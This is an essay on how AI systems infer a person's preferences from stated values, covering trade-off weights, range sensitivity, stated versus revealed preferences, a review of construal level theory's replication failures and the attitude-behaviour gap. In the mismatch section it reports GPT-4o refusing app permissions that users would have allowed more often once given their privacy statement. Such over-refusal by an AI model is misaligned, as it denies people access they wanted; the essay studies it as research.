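# Abstract Stated Values and Concrete Choices in AI Preference Inference

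## Stated values, concrete choices and what a model infers

Preference inference is the estimation of what a person would choose or endorse from limited evidence, such as an interview, a questionnaire or a record of earlier decisions. AI systems do it whenever they act for someone who has not specified every answer in advance, such as when they sort messages, pick a product or respond to a permission request. Most of what people volunteer about themselves is general, but the system has to make particular decisions, which usually involve trade-offs between things the person values. Whether general statements are enough to predict those decisions is partly a question about language models, but it is also a question about people, and that question is much older.

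Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer that privacy matters more to her than convenience. A language model reads the transcript and then has to choose her phone settings. It must decide whether the map app can have her location all the time or only while the app is open, and whether the messaging app can read her contacts, which would save her typing in forty numbers. Every setting that protects her data requires more effort from her or removes some function, and she hasn't said how much effort or lost function she would accept.

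In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to write a short statement of how they feel about sharing personal information. The users then allowed or denied permission requests from 14 popular Android apps, making 14,682 decisions in total. GPT-4o, now an old model, decided the same requests twice, once without any information about the user and once with the user's statement in its prompt. It agreed with the user 66.5% of the time without the statement and 70.4% with it. The effect varied widely, with the statement raising agreement by as much as 55 percentage points for some users and lowering it by as much as 33 for others. Among the ten users whose agreement with the model fell most, the researchers found some whose strong statements contradicted their own decisions, and others who wrote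 balanced statements and made mixed decisions.

There is little evidence so far that better models can infer more from the same sentence. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, gave nine newer models information about 1,000 real users and asked the models to predict each user's answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers, compared with 36.3% without that information. Most of the answers were on four- or five-point scales, so these figures are not comparable with the allow-or-deny figure above. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

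### Terms

Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to reveal what they want, such as Ruth's interview, a rating scale, or a forced choice between two settings. Its granularity is how specific the question is about the action, the situation, the time, and what the person would give up. For example, "Would you let this taxi app see your location for one ride, if the driver could not otherwise find you?" is much more granular than "Do you care about privacy?", which specifies almost none of these.

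Ruth gave the interviewer an abstract value, a general statement of what matters to her that doesn't specify a situation or what she would give up. Picking a setting is a concrete choice, a selection among specified options in a specified situation that usually sacrifices some of another value. The trade-off lies between the two and is how much of one valued thing a person gives up for an amount of another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines it as the gain on one objective that would make up for a loss on another.

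An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct a system to satisfy, which may be a reward model (a second model that scores outputs), a set of principles or a profile of one user. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the term more narrowly, for a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. They also distinguish eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a target, and training a model on it. These stages are worth separating even for a single user, because each has its own errors. Ruth may put her view badly, a summary of the interview may reduce her to "privacy-first user", and the model may then apply that label where she never would.

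A stated preference is what a person or model says they prefer, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction from economics to language models. It says that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. Revealed preferences come from behaviour constrained by context and trade-offs.

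Stated values and concrete choices are not always easy to separate. A choice on a questionnaire has no consequences, so some researchers would count it as another stated preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reserves the word "revealed" for cases where a model has to perform the task it picked. By that standard, the phone users above only stated what they would do. Some of them also reported which permissions they had granted on their own phones, and in 77% of 472 matching cases they had allowed the same access in the study. That is fair evidence that the survey decisions resemble real ones, at least for granting access. Android does not distinguish a denied permission from one the user was never asked about, so refusals could not be checked in the same way. The question format can also affect the result. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 24 language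 models and found that the match between stated and revealed preferences depended heavily on whether the questions offered answers such as "depends".

### What a model has to go on

Developers can give a model four main kinds of evidence about what people want. An interview records a person's account in their own words, and some researchers put the whole transcript in the prompt. Value scores come from standard questionnaires, such as the Human Values Scale in the European Social Survey, and summarize a person as a set of numbers for broad values.

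Unlike stated values, past choices can guide a decision without any mention of values. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) gives a simple example in which a user has judged it appropriate for an AI agent to send a bank their full social security number to open a checking account. A later request is for only part of the number, for the same bank and purpose. The agent can infer that this is also appropriate without knowing how much the user cares about privacy, whereas a general privacy norm would be too coarse to capture the individual's view. A series of choices can also reveal someone's tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates what a platform gains by choosing, for each prompt, the language model that best suits the user. With full knowledge of the user's tastes, the platform's choice beats the model with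 the highest average rating 65% of the time, compared with 60% after 40 comparisons between pairs of responses.

Written principles usually concern everyone rather than one person. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of norms, a language model uses the list to generate comparisons between possible outputs, and the developers train on those comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such principles are vague, that many of them may apply to one output, and that the list doesn't determine which should take priority. Principles from one public consultation included that the AI should "always do the right thing" and that it should "be fun". Ruth's sentence is better than most principles of this kind because it at least ranks two values.

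### Why the ranking does not settle the choice

Put numbers on it. Score every setting from 0 to 1 on privacy and from 0 to 1 on convenience, and let Ruth's utility, the overall worth of a setting to her, be a weighted sum:

U = w_p × privacy + w_c × convenience, where w_p + w_c = 1

Option A is strict and scores 1.0 on privacy and 0.2 on convenience. Option B leaks a little and works well, with 0.7 on privacy and 0.8 on convenience. Writing 1 − w_p for w_c gives:

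U(A) = 1.0 w_p + 0.2 (1 − w_p) = 0.2 + 0.8 w_p

U(B) = 0.7 w_p + 0.8 (1 − w_p) = 0.8 − 0.1 w_p

A is better when 0.9 w_p exceeds 0.6, that is, when w_p exceeds 2/3. "Privacy matters more" implies only that w_p exceeds 1/2.

| Ruth's weight on privacy | U(A) | U(B) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.72 | A |

Two people with these two weights could both sincerely say Ruth's sentence and want opposite settings. If a model can infer only that w_p lies between 1/2 and 1, and treats every value in that range as equally likely, its best guess is A, which will be right two times in three. That average is tolerable, but the model will be wrong about everyone who values privacy more than convenience and would still pick B.

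Let p be the private option's lead on privacy and c the convenient option's lead on convenience. The private option wins when w_p exceeds c / (p + c), which here is 0.6 / 0.9. Ranking privacy above convenience is therefore enough to decide the choice only when p is at least as large as c. When c is larger, someone has to specify a numerical weight for privacy.

One observed choice supplies part of it. If Ruth picks B, her weight is below 2/3, and her statement to the interviewer already puts it above 1/2, so the remaining range is a third of what the statement alone allowed. If she picks A, the weight is above 2/3. Without the statement, choosing B would reveal much less, because someone who cared nothing for privacy would choose it too. After either choice, the model can predict what she would pick from any pair of settings whose threshold falls outside the remaining range. It can also work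 out what to ask next. If she picked B, a pair where the private option leads by 0.5 on privacy and trails by 0.7 on convenience has a threshold of 7/12, so her answer would cut the range in half.

All this assumes that the weights stay the same across situations, that the two scores add, and that Ruth did not tap the wrong button. With real people, a choice makes some weights more likely than others but does not set a strict limit on them.

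### Importance depends on the range

A further problem, long known to decision analysts, is that the weights above have meaning only relative to the ends of the two scales. Fischer (1995) sets out the standard rule that analysts fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst outcomes in the decision at hand, so an attribute's weight should grow with the gap between them.

Now suppose Ruth tells the interviewer that privacy is three times as important to her as convenience. That makes w_p equal to 0.75, which is above the 2/3 threshold, so the model picks A. But suppose the worst privacy outcome she had in mind was twice as bad as the worst one on this phone, say an app that took her messages as well as her location. On that longer scale, A's lead over B on privacy shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. The threshold rises to 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8, so the model picks B. Her words and the two settings are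 the same in both cases, but the choice changes with the range of privacy outcomes she had in mind, which the interviewer did not ask about.

People do not reliably correct for this themselves. Baron (2000) writes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that they find it easy to rank health above money without paying much attention to the amount of either. In one experiment he describes, people were willing to pay on average only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Fischer's own test used job offers. When he doubled the range of vacation days from 10–20 to 5–25, people who rated importance directly gave vacation no more weight against a fixed $10,000 range of salaries. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports a milder insensitivity, in which people adjust their weights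 to the range but by less than the theory requires. Baron quotes Keeney calling this insensitivity "the most common critical mistake".

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and don't revise that judgment when an experimenter makes a fairly spurious change to the options. That may well be true of Ruth. If so, her judgment makes sense, but the model still can't tell which range she meant.

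The solution is to ask about specific amounts. In the swing-weight method, people compare whole ranges, for example by judging that going from 5 to 25 vacation days matters a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000 in salary. In a direct trade-off, they adjust one range until the two matter equally, for example by lowering the top salary. Both methods brought Fischer's respondents closer to the doubling that the theory requires. In a variant that Baron describes, people choose both intervals, one on each scale, so that the two are worth the same to them. For Ruth, the question might be how many extra minutes a week she would accept to keep her location from one particular app.

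Even so, a person's trade-offs can change from one decision to another, so an interviewer can't measure them once and reuse them everywhere. Baron asked 53 people how much they would pay to avoid travelling to a shop, first for a $90 CD player and then for a $270 television. They valued cutting the trip from an hour and a half to half an hour at about $16 an hour for the CD player and about $29 an hour for the television, although the time saved was the same. People seem to have judged the money as a proportion of the price, so a model that learned Ruth's trade-offs from cheap purchases could misjudge her on expensive ones.

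### Five reasons for a mismatch

When Ruth's settings do not seem to match what she told the interviewer, there are at least five possible explanations. They call for different remedies, and the evidence presented later relates to one or another of them.

1. The statement lacks trade-off information. A Ruth with a weight of 0.6 who picks B has not contradicted herself at all, and the model simply knew too little. The remedy is a question about amounts, or one or two well-chosen choices.

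2. The interviewer measured the statement and the choice at different levels of specificity, asking about privacy in general when the decision concerns one app on one afternoon. This is a separate fault from a missing trade-off. "I dislike sharing my location with weather apps" is specific and still has no price in it, while "I would put up with a lot of bother to keep my data private" has a rough price and no situation. Attitude researchers have a rule for such cases, the principle of compatibility, and construal level theory offers one account of why people think differently about the general and the particular. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, had a model write short profiles of people from their survey answers and predict other answers from the profile. On whether a smart home assistant may share particular data,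 profiles built from similar decisions reached 87% accuracy and profiles built from general attitudes reached 67%. On a survey about biometric login the figures were 63% and 50%. Some of the first gap probably comes from format, since the smart-home survey put well over a hundred questions of identical structure to each person. And one result points the other way. Groschupp and colleagues assigned people at random to general questions or to questions about their phones, and found no significant difference in how well the model then matched them. Perhaps asking about phones is still not specific enough, if the decision is about a taxi app and a contact list. The remedy, if this is the fault, is to elicit views at the granularity of the decision.

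3. Ruth presented herself favourably. She may care rather little about privacy and know that caring sounds better. More detail in the interview would only give her more room to do it, so the remedy is neutral wording or greater reliance on what she does. Groschupp and colleagues took some precautions of this kind, keeping loaded words such as "privacy" out of their questions and showing people a spread of acceptable answers.

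4. Ruth acts against a value she does hold. *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, a paper Susan Athey wrote with colleagues from a field experiment at MIT, found that people who profess to care about privacy gave up private data quite easily for a small incentive. The incentive was pizza, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), which quotes Athey on how people dislike losing their privacy and yet "tend not to make choices that correspond to those preferences". Some commentators draw the opposite moral, that the choices show what privacy is really worth to people, and the pizza alone cannot refute them. Another finding in the paper is harder to explain that way. Irrelevant but reassuring information about privacy protection made people less likely to avoid surveillance. Nothing about the stakes had changed, so it is hard to see the shift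 as a considered trade-off. Here the remedy cannot be to copy the choices. Asking again after some reflection is one possibility. When Groschupp and colleagues showed users 611 decisions on which the model had disagreed with them, along with its reasons, the users sided with the model in 49% of cases, and in 60% of those where they had originally allowed access. It is not clear how much of this was reflection and how much was a persuasive explanation.

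5. The model applies the stated value more rigidly than Ruth does. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had two models answer attitude questions in the role of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, using each respondent's profile and personal values. Measured against the variation in the human answers, the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in those of the people themselves. The phone study has a small version of the same thing. On requests that came down to personal taste, GPT-4o refused access that the user would have allowed in 5.9% of cases without the user's statement and in 15.9% with it. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats this as a problem of selection. Each known preference should be either applied or suppressed in a given context, and models lean towards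 applying it. A longer interview would not help much with that. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) concludes that effective personalization depends less on how much a model knows about a user than on picking out the values that bear on the query.

A single mismatch rarely shows which of these explanations applies. One user in the data that Flemings and Annavaram collected agrees that it usually bothers them when online companies ask for personal information, but also reports often sharing identifiers such as a name or phone number with a chatbot. Flemings and Annavaram attribute such cases to people departing from their own attitudes, and use this to explain why stated attitudes alone often predicted data sharing slightly less well than past experience with AI did. They may be right, but the attitude question mentions no benefit from sharing and asks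 about online companies in general, while the behaviour concerns chatbots, so the user may have been consistent all along. Telling the explanations apart requires a design that changes one thing at a time, for instance by asking the same people the same question with and without a trade-off.

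## Construal level theory and its replication

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman introduced construal level theory in the late 1990s. They propose that people think of distant things in terms of their purpose and close things in terms of their details, and that this changes what people want. If they are right, an interview about ideals could overstate how much privacy Ruth wants on her phone, even if she answers carefully and honestly. Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory, but recent attempts to repeat the basic ones have found much smaller effects than the originals, and often none.

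### Distance and abstraction

To construe something is to represent it mentally in a particular way. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal* (2003), distinguish high-level construals, which keep the few general features that convey the essence of an event, from low-level construals, which include concrete and incidental details. Changing a high-level feature affects the event's meaning much more than changing a low-level one. For example, a scientist can think of an afternoon's work at a high level as "advancing science" or at a low level as entering the data collected that morning.

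Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. The theory includes four kinds. For Ruth, an app she might install next year is distant in time, and a server on another continent is distant in space. A stranger's medical records are socially distant, and a data breach that almost certainly won't happen is distant in likelihood. According to the theory, more distance of any kind leads to a more abstract construal.

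Trope and Liberman trace this to habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and they can put off thinking about them until then. They come to associate distance with abstraction, and go on thinking abstractly about remote events even when they have all the details. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) add in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* that abstract ideas are also more useful for thinking about unfamiliar times and places. For example, a request to "play a CD" works only where there are CDs, but a request to play some music works almost anywhere.

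### Abstraction and what people choose

The theory also claims that how people value an option depends on how they construe it. It predicts that people considering a more distant option give more weight to the worth of the outcome (its desirability) and less to the time and effort needed to reach it (its feasibility).

Liberman and Trope tested this in 1998 with students at Tel Aviv University, who had to choose two course assignments, one to receive immediately and the other nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. Some assignments were on interesting topics such as romantic love but required reading in English, a foreign language for these students. Others were on dull topics with readings in Hebrew. Students favored ease over interest for the immediate assignment, but not for the later one, where they favored interest.

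Another of their experiments bears more directly on trade-offs. People said how many hours they would spend on various activities, either next week or in a week a year away. They planned 67.5 hours for next week and 81.5 for the distant one. For next week, people who planned more hours of study planned fewer of everything else (a correlation of −0.42). For the distant week the correlation was 0.09, so they seem to have considered each activity separately and forgotten that time spent on one would leave less for the others. In an interview about ideals, Ruth could make the same mistake by endorsing privacy, then convenience, then spontaneity, without considering what she would give up for each.

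Personal values are abstract, so the theory implies that they should guide distant plans more than near ones. A review quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* mentions a 1995 study by Feather in which values failed to predict about a quarter of the hypothetical choices. In *When values matter*, Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009) tested whether distance affects how well values predict intentions. According to *Manipulating the odds*, a later paper on cheating, they measured people's values and then had them read eleven vignettes, each about an action that fitted one of those values. In the first two of four experiments, values correlated more strongly with intentions for the distant future than with intentions for the near future. In the third, practical considerations predicted intentions for the nearer situation. In the fourth, values matched intentions better both when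 people planned a behaviour for later and when they construed the same behaviour at a higher level.

All of these results concern intentions. They show that people's plans for next year agree with their values, which is not evidence that they will carry out those plans.

### What this would imply for an interview

An interview about ideals is distant in several ways, because it usually specifies no date, uses hypothetical examples, and often concerns people in general. The scoring of Ruth's two phone settings can show what would follow if the theory were true.

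Suppose that when she chooses a setting, privacy counts 1.5 times as much as convenience, which gives it the weight of 0.6 used earlier. She then prefers option B, the setting that leaks a little and works well. Suppose also that thinking about privacy in general makes it count 50% more, which raises the ratio to 2.25 and her weight on privacy to 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. That is above the threshold of 2/3, so a model that relies on the interview picks option A.

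More generally, let r be the ratio of the two weights at the moment of decision, and let k be the factor by which distance raises it. A weight of 2/3 corresponds to a ratio of 2, so the model picks wrongly when:

r < 2 < k × r

With k = 1.5, this includes everyone whose ratio at the moment of decision is between 1.33 and 2. All of them want B and get A, and nobody who wants A gets B, so the errors don't cancel out across users.

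Asking about amounts would not solve the problem either. If the interviewer asked how many minutes a week Ruth would give up for privacy in an ideal world, she might answer sincerely and precisely, and the model would calculate a ratio of 2.25 from her answer. The interviewer would have to ask about a decision close at hand. Researchers who evaluate such systems could also be misled. If they compare a model's predictions with what people say they would choose in a hypothetical future, stated values will seem to predict better than they do for the decisions the system has to make. None of this shows whether the distant weights are a mistake or an improvement, but the economist Robin Hanson concludes in *Beware Far Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people choosing for the far future attend too much to basic values.

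However, the theory may not predict more weight on privacy. Privacy seems to be the high-level consideration because it is a value, while typing in forty phone numbers is a matter of effort. But Trope and Liberman also classify features by their relevance to a goal. In one of their experiments, people chose between a radio with good sound and a poor clock and one with poor sound and a good clock. Distance increased their preference for good sound, since that is what a radio is for. A map app is for helping people find their way, so by that standard its function is primary and privacy is incidental, and distance should make Ruth care less about privacy.

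A similar difficulty arises when two values conflict. *Manipulating the odds* describes work by Rixom and Mishra, who found that an abstract frame of mind made people more honest. But it made them less honest when dishonesty would bring money to a charity, presumably because they focused on benevolence. Abstraction may strengthen whichever value is most prominent, but a model would need to identify that value.

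### How psychologists measure abstraction

The most widely used measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists 25 everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", people choose between "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of times they choose the abstract description, which gives the reason for the action.

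In the founding experiment of 1998, 32 people completed a 19-item version. Half imagined doing these things tomorrow and half next year. Those thinking about next year chose more abstract descriptions. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues calculate an effect size of d = 0.92 from the experiment's published statistics. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means that a random person from the next-year group outscores a random person from the tomorrow group 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

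An experiment this small can greatly overstate an effect. With 16 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d exceeds about 0.72. If the true effect were 0.2, most experiments of this size would produce no significant result, and the significant estimates would be at least three and a half times the true effect. If journals published mostly significant results, most published effects would then be large.

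### The evidence before 2026

Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers in a meta-analysis. They found a reliable, medium-sized effect of distance on both abstraction and its consequences for judgment and behaviour, and it held across research groups and settings. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood later reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* that the estimate for time and abstraction was about d = 0.5. They acknowledge that the meta-analysis, which Ledgerwood also worked on, probably overestimated the effect, since it showed some signs of publication bias.

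Sánchez and colleagues also list earlier experiments that varied distance and used the Behavior Identification Form. Four experiments with 26 to 68 participants found effects of 0.54 to 0.88, and one with 150 participants found an effect of 0.34. The largest, an unpublished study by Bar-Anan with 897 participants, found an effect of −0.18, meaning that people thinking about the distant future chose slightly more concrete descriptions. The effects shrink as samples grow, as one would expect if small studies were published only when they found an effect.

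Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data from the meta-analysis in 2024 with a statistical method that corrects for such selection. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero, and that the literature contained far more positive results than studies of that size should produce. However, Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about the method, argues that its assumptions pull estimates towards zero, so a result near zero is not by itself evidence that there is no effect. Even if that argument is right, the surplus of positive results is reason enough to distrust the figure of 0.5.

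New data are more informative than further corrections. Sánchez and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested 520 students at the University of California, Davis. To make the distance vivid, they had each student select the date one day or one year ahead and then spend a minute imagining life at that time. They excluded students who picked the wrong date or failed other checks, leaving 485. Students who imagined life a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined the next day. The effect was d = 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.455). A random student from the year-ahead group would outscore one from the day-ahead group about 58% of the time.

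*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reported a wider check with worse results for the theory. Researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals, 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2 or less.

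### The multilab replication

Calderon and colleagues then ran the largest test so far, with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. They fixed their methods and main analysis before collecting data. Their choice of experiments favoured the theory, because they excluded those that others had already failed to replicate and those whose original results had not clearly supported it. They repeated the 1998 experiment to test distance in time and a 2006 experiment by Fujita and colleagues to test distance in space. In the 2006 experiment, people imagined moving to a new apartment nearby or far away. They found no suitable original for social distance or likelihood, so they built new experiments on the same pattern.

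Each participant took part in one of the four experiments, in either the near or the distant condition. Positive effects support the theory.

| Kind of distance | Near and distant conditions | Abstract choices, near and distant | Original d | New d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Apartment just outside the home city; outside a far-off city | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
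| Social | Actions of a similar person; of a dissimilar person | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving; a 5% chance | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only temporal distance had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was 9% of the size of the original. The two groups' average scores differed by a third of one answer on a 19-item form. A random person from the distant group would outscore one from the near group about 52% of the time, and a researcher would need nearly 5,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each experiment was large enough to have more than a 99.9% chance of detecting a d of 0.23, the bottom of the range that Soderberg and colleagues gave after correcting for bias.

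Social distance had a clear effect in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, but the questionnaire seems to be responsible. A reviewer had pointed out that the abstract descriptions might simply sound better. For example, "securing the house" sounds more admirable than "putting a key in the lock". Separate groups of raters confirmed this. When raters compared the two descriptions of each action, they judged the abstract ones more positive by 0.75 standard deviations on average. Participants apparently chose the more flattering descriptions, which tended to be abstract, for someone like themselves. Once the researchers controlled for this difference, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006. The same correction slightly raised the effect of distance in time, from 0.08 to 0.12.

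This confound also matters for interviews about values. If abstract descriptions of conduct are usually more flattering than concrete ones, someone who wants to make a good impression will tend to speak abstractly. An interviewer could then mistake this self-presentation for an effect of abstract thinking.

### The defence of the theory

Two commentaries appeared in the same journal. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* (2026) raises concerns about design and measurement, but mainly argues that psychologists should track how a theory changes as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026) defends the theory directly. It objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, that translations lost the intended meaning, and that the distance instructions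 were weak, confusing or confounded with valence (how positive something sounds). It also reports an effect of time in both a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study.

Inattention was common but can't explain much of why the effect was so small. In the time experiment, 21.5% of participants could not correctly say afterwards when they were meant to imagine the actions happening. If all of them answered as though they had never read the instruction, the effect among the rest would be about 0.08 / 0.785, or 0.10. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero.

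Each laboratory that translated the materials had them independently translated back into English. If poor translations had hidden a real effect, the effect should have been larger among people who read the original English, but the researchers found no evidence that it varied by country or language. That does not rule out problems in particular laboratories.

The complaint about weak instructions is more persuasive. To check that the instructions worked, Calderon and colleagues had participants rate the distance in an experiment other than their own. Participants rated next year as feeling about one standard deviation further away than tomorrow. But the question explained what "close" and "distant" mean, and the ratings don't show that anyone felt the distance while choosing between descriptions of locking a door. Sánchez and colleagues had people select a date and spend a minute imagining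 their lives, and found an effect more than three times as large. The different instructions could explain the larger effect, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

None of this supports the original result, however. The 1998 experiment used the same brief instruction, and if that instruction is too weak to change how people think, its effect of 0.92 must have come from something else. Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time, so there is little disagreement that one exists. The confidence intervals from the two large studies overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a single true effect in that range would fit both. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) predicted before the data came in that the effect would be below 0.2, which was right for all four kinds of distance.

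A better defence is that the Behavior Identification Form captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction. The form contrasts why people do something with how they do it, but the theory also covers other contrasts, such as broad and narrow categories. Calderon and colleagues accept this limit. They had tried to validate five measures for use on a computer, and only this one changed as expected when they directly asked people to imagine events more abstractly or more concretely. Its scores changed a lot (d = 1.42), so an insensitive questionnaire probably doesn't explain the small effects of distance.

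### What survives

Construal level theory combines several claims that could be true or false separately, though psychologists often treat distance and abstraction as interchangeable. Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance causes abstraction, not whether abstraction strengthens the link between values and intentions or whether people answer abstract and concrete questions differently.

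The claim that distance causes abstraction has weak support for time and very little for space, social distance or likelihood, at least for the kind of abstraction the questionnaire measures. An interviewer who wants Ruth to think concretely will therefore gain little by changing "next year" to "tomorrow". Asking her to describe the situation in concrete terms should work far better, since direct instructions had an effect of 1.42.

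The claim that abstraction strengthens the link between values and intentions rests mainly on work by Eyal and colleagues and on Rixom and Mishra's honesty experiments. Eyal and colleagues' fourth experiment is especially important because the way people construed the behaviour made a difference. Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) describes a study in which just over 1,000 people wrote about a day in the future. Those who imagined a distant day lived more in line with their values afterwards than those who imagined a day a few weeks away. But the researchers varied distance, and those who imagined a distant day also felt more connected to their future selves, which could explain the result without any change in abstraction.

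Research on moral judgment gives conflicting results. In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope found that people judged distant wrongs more harshly than near ones. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract, and that details such as the precautions someone took tend to soften a judgment. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, manipulated construal directly by asking 34 students about looking after their health. Some explained why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on, while others explained how they would do it, in increasingly specific steps. The students then judged four acts, including cheating in an exam and eating a dead pet dog. On a scale where 5 is the harshest judgment, the "how" group averaged 3.67 and the "why" group 2.55. Concrete thinking also led to warmer judgments of good deeds. When Gong and Medin repeated one of the 2008 experiments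 with its original materials, people judged near events more harshly than distant ones, the reverse of the 2008 finding.

Gong and Medin suggest that concrete descriptions provoke stronger reactions because they are easier to picture. This is plausible, but their five experiments had between 32 and 46 participants each and deserve the same suspicion as the early work on distance. Tal Eyal, who cooperated with them, repeated two of the experiments in Israel. One result was in the same direction but not statistically reliable, and the other showed little effect. Researchers also disagree about what earlier studies found. Gong and Medin report that a 2012 paper by Lammers found milder judgments under abstract thinking, while Žeželj and Jokić, in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014), report that it found harsher ones. A harsh judgment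 is not the same as a decision that follows one's values, so these experiments are only indirect evidence against Eyal and colleagues.

Even if abstraction strengthens the influence of values, it can explain why distance does so only if distance makes people think abstractly enough. Suppose distance works only by raising abstraction, and raises it by 0.08 standard deviations. Even if the influence of values rose by one standard deviation for each standard deviation of abstraction, distance would raise that influence by only 0.08 standard deviations. Calderon and colleagues ask how such small effects could produce the large consequences reported in the literature. Either those consequences are exaggerated too, or distance works in some other way. For instance, people may know less about the obstacles they will face next year.

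The claim that people answer abstract and concrete questions differently doesn't depend on psychological distance. For example, an interviewer can ask someone a general question about privacy today, or a specific question about one permission for an app they will install next year. Experiments that pose moral questions in both general and specific terms test this claim more directly. The principle of compatibility is a rival explanation for why general values predict specific choices poorly, and it requires only that the question and the choice differ in specificity.

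Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by varying the date and the specificity of a question independently. Construal level theory implies that Ruth's answer to a specific question about next year should reflect her values more than her answer to the same question about tomorrow. If specificity matters instead, her answers to the two specific questions should predict her settings about equally well, and her answer to a general question should predict them less well, even if the question is about tomorrow. Specificity seems the more likely explanation, because the date changed people's answers so little in the multilab replication.

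## General attitudes and single acts

Psychologists knew long before construal level theory that the values people express can be a poor guide to what they do. This difference is called the value-action gap, a term now also applied to language models. Early studies found such a wide gap that some researchers wondered whether stated views influenced behaviour at all. Much of the gap came from comparing answers to general questions with single acts. Some of it has other causes and remains even when the question describes the act exactly.

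Most of this research concerns attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable evaluations of something, such as a group of people, a church or the act of taking a pill. Values are more general because they apply across situations.

### How psychologists found the gap

In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded whether hotels and restaurants served them. Nearly all did. He then wrote to each establishment to ask whether it would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests", and almost all that replied said no.

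In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues describe several objections to this result. Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the people who answered the letters may not have been the people who served the couple. If an owner wrote the reply and a waiter brought the food, neither of them acted inconsistently. Donald Campbell had argued in 1963 that turning away guests in person is harder than refusing them by letter, so someone with a moderate prejudice might refuse them only by letter. In a 2012 study, bed and breakfasts declined or ignored emailed requests more often from a man travelling with a male partner than from a man travelling with a woman, but accepted every request by phone. This study has the same weakness that Dillehay identified, because the researchers phoned different establishments from the ones they had emailed.

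Corey avoided this problem in 1937 by studying the same people twice. He measured college students' attitudes towards cheating at the start of a semester, then let them score their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated.

By the late 1960s there were at least 45 studies of this kind, on subjects from job satisfaction and absenteeism to attitudes towards unions and attendance at union meetings. Wicker reviewed them in 1969 and concluded that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 0.30 is little help in predicting what an individual will do. If attitudes and behaviour both follow bell curves, knowing only whether a person's attitude is above or below average allows a correct guess about which half of the behaviour scale they fall in about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Kelman objected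 that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where the relationship was much stronger, but most social psychologists accepted that they had a problem.

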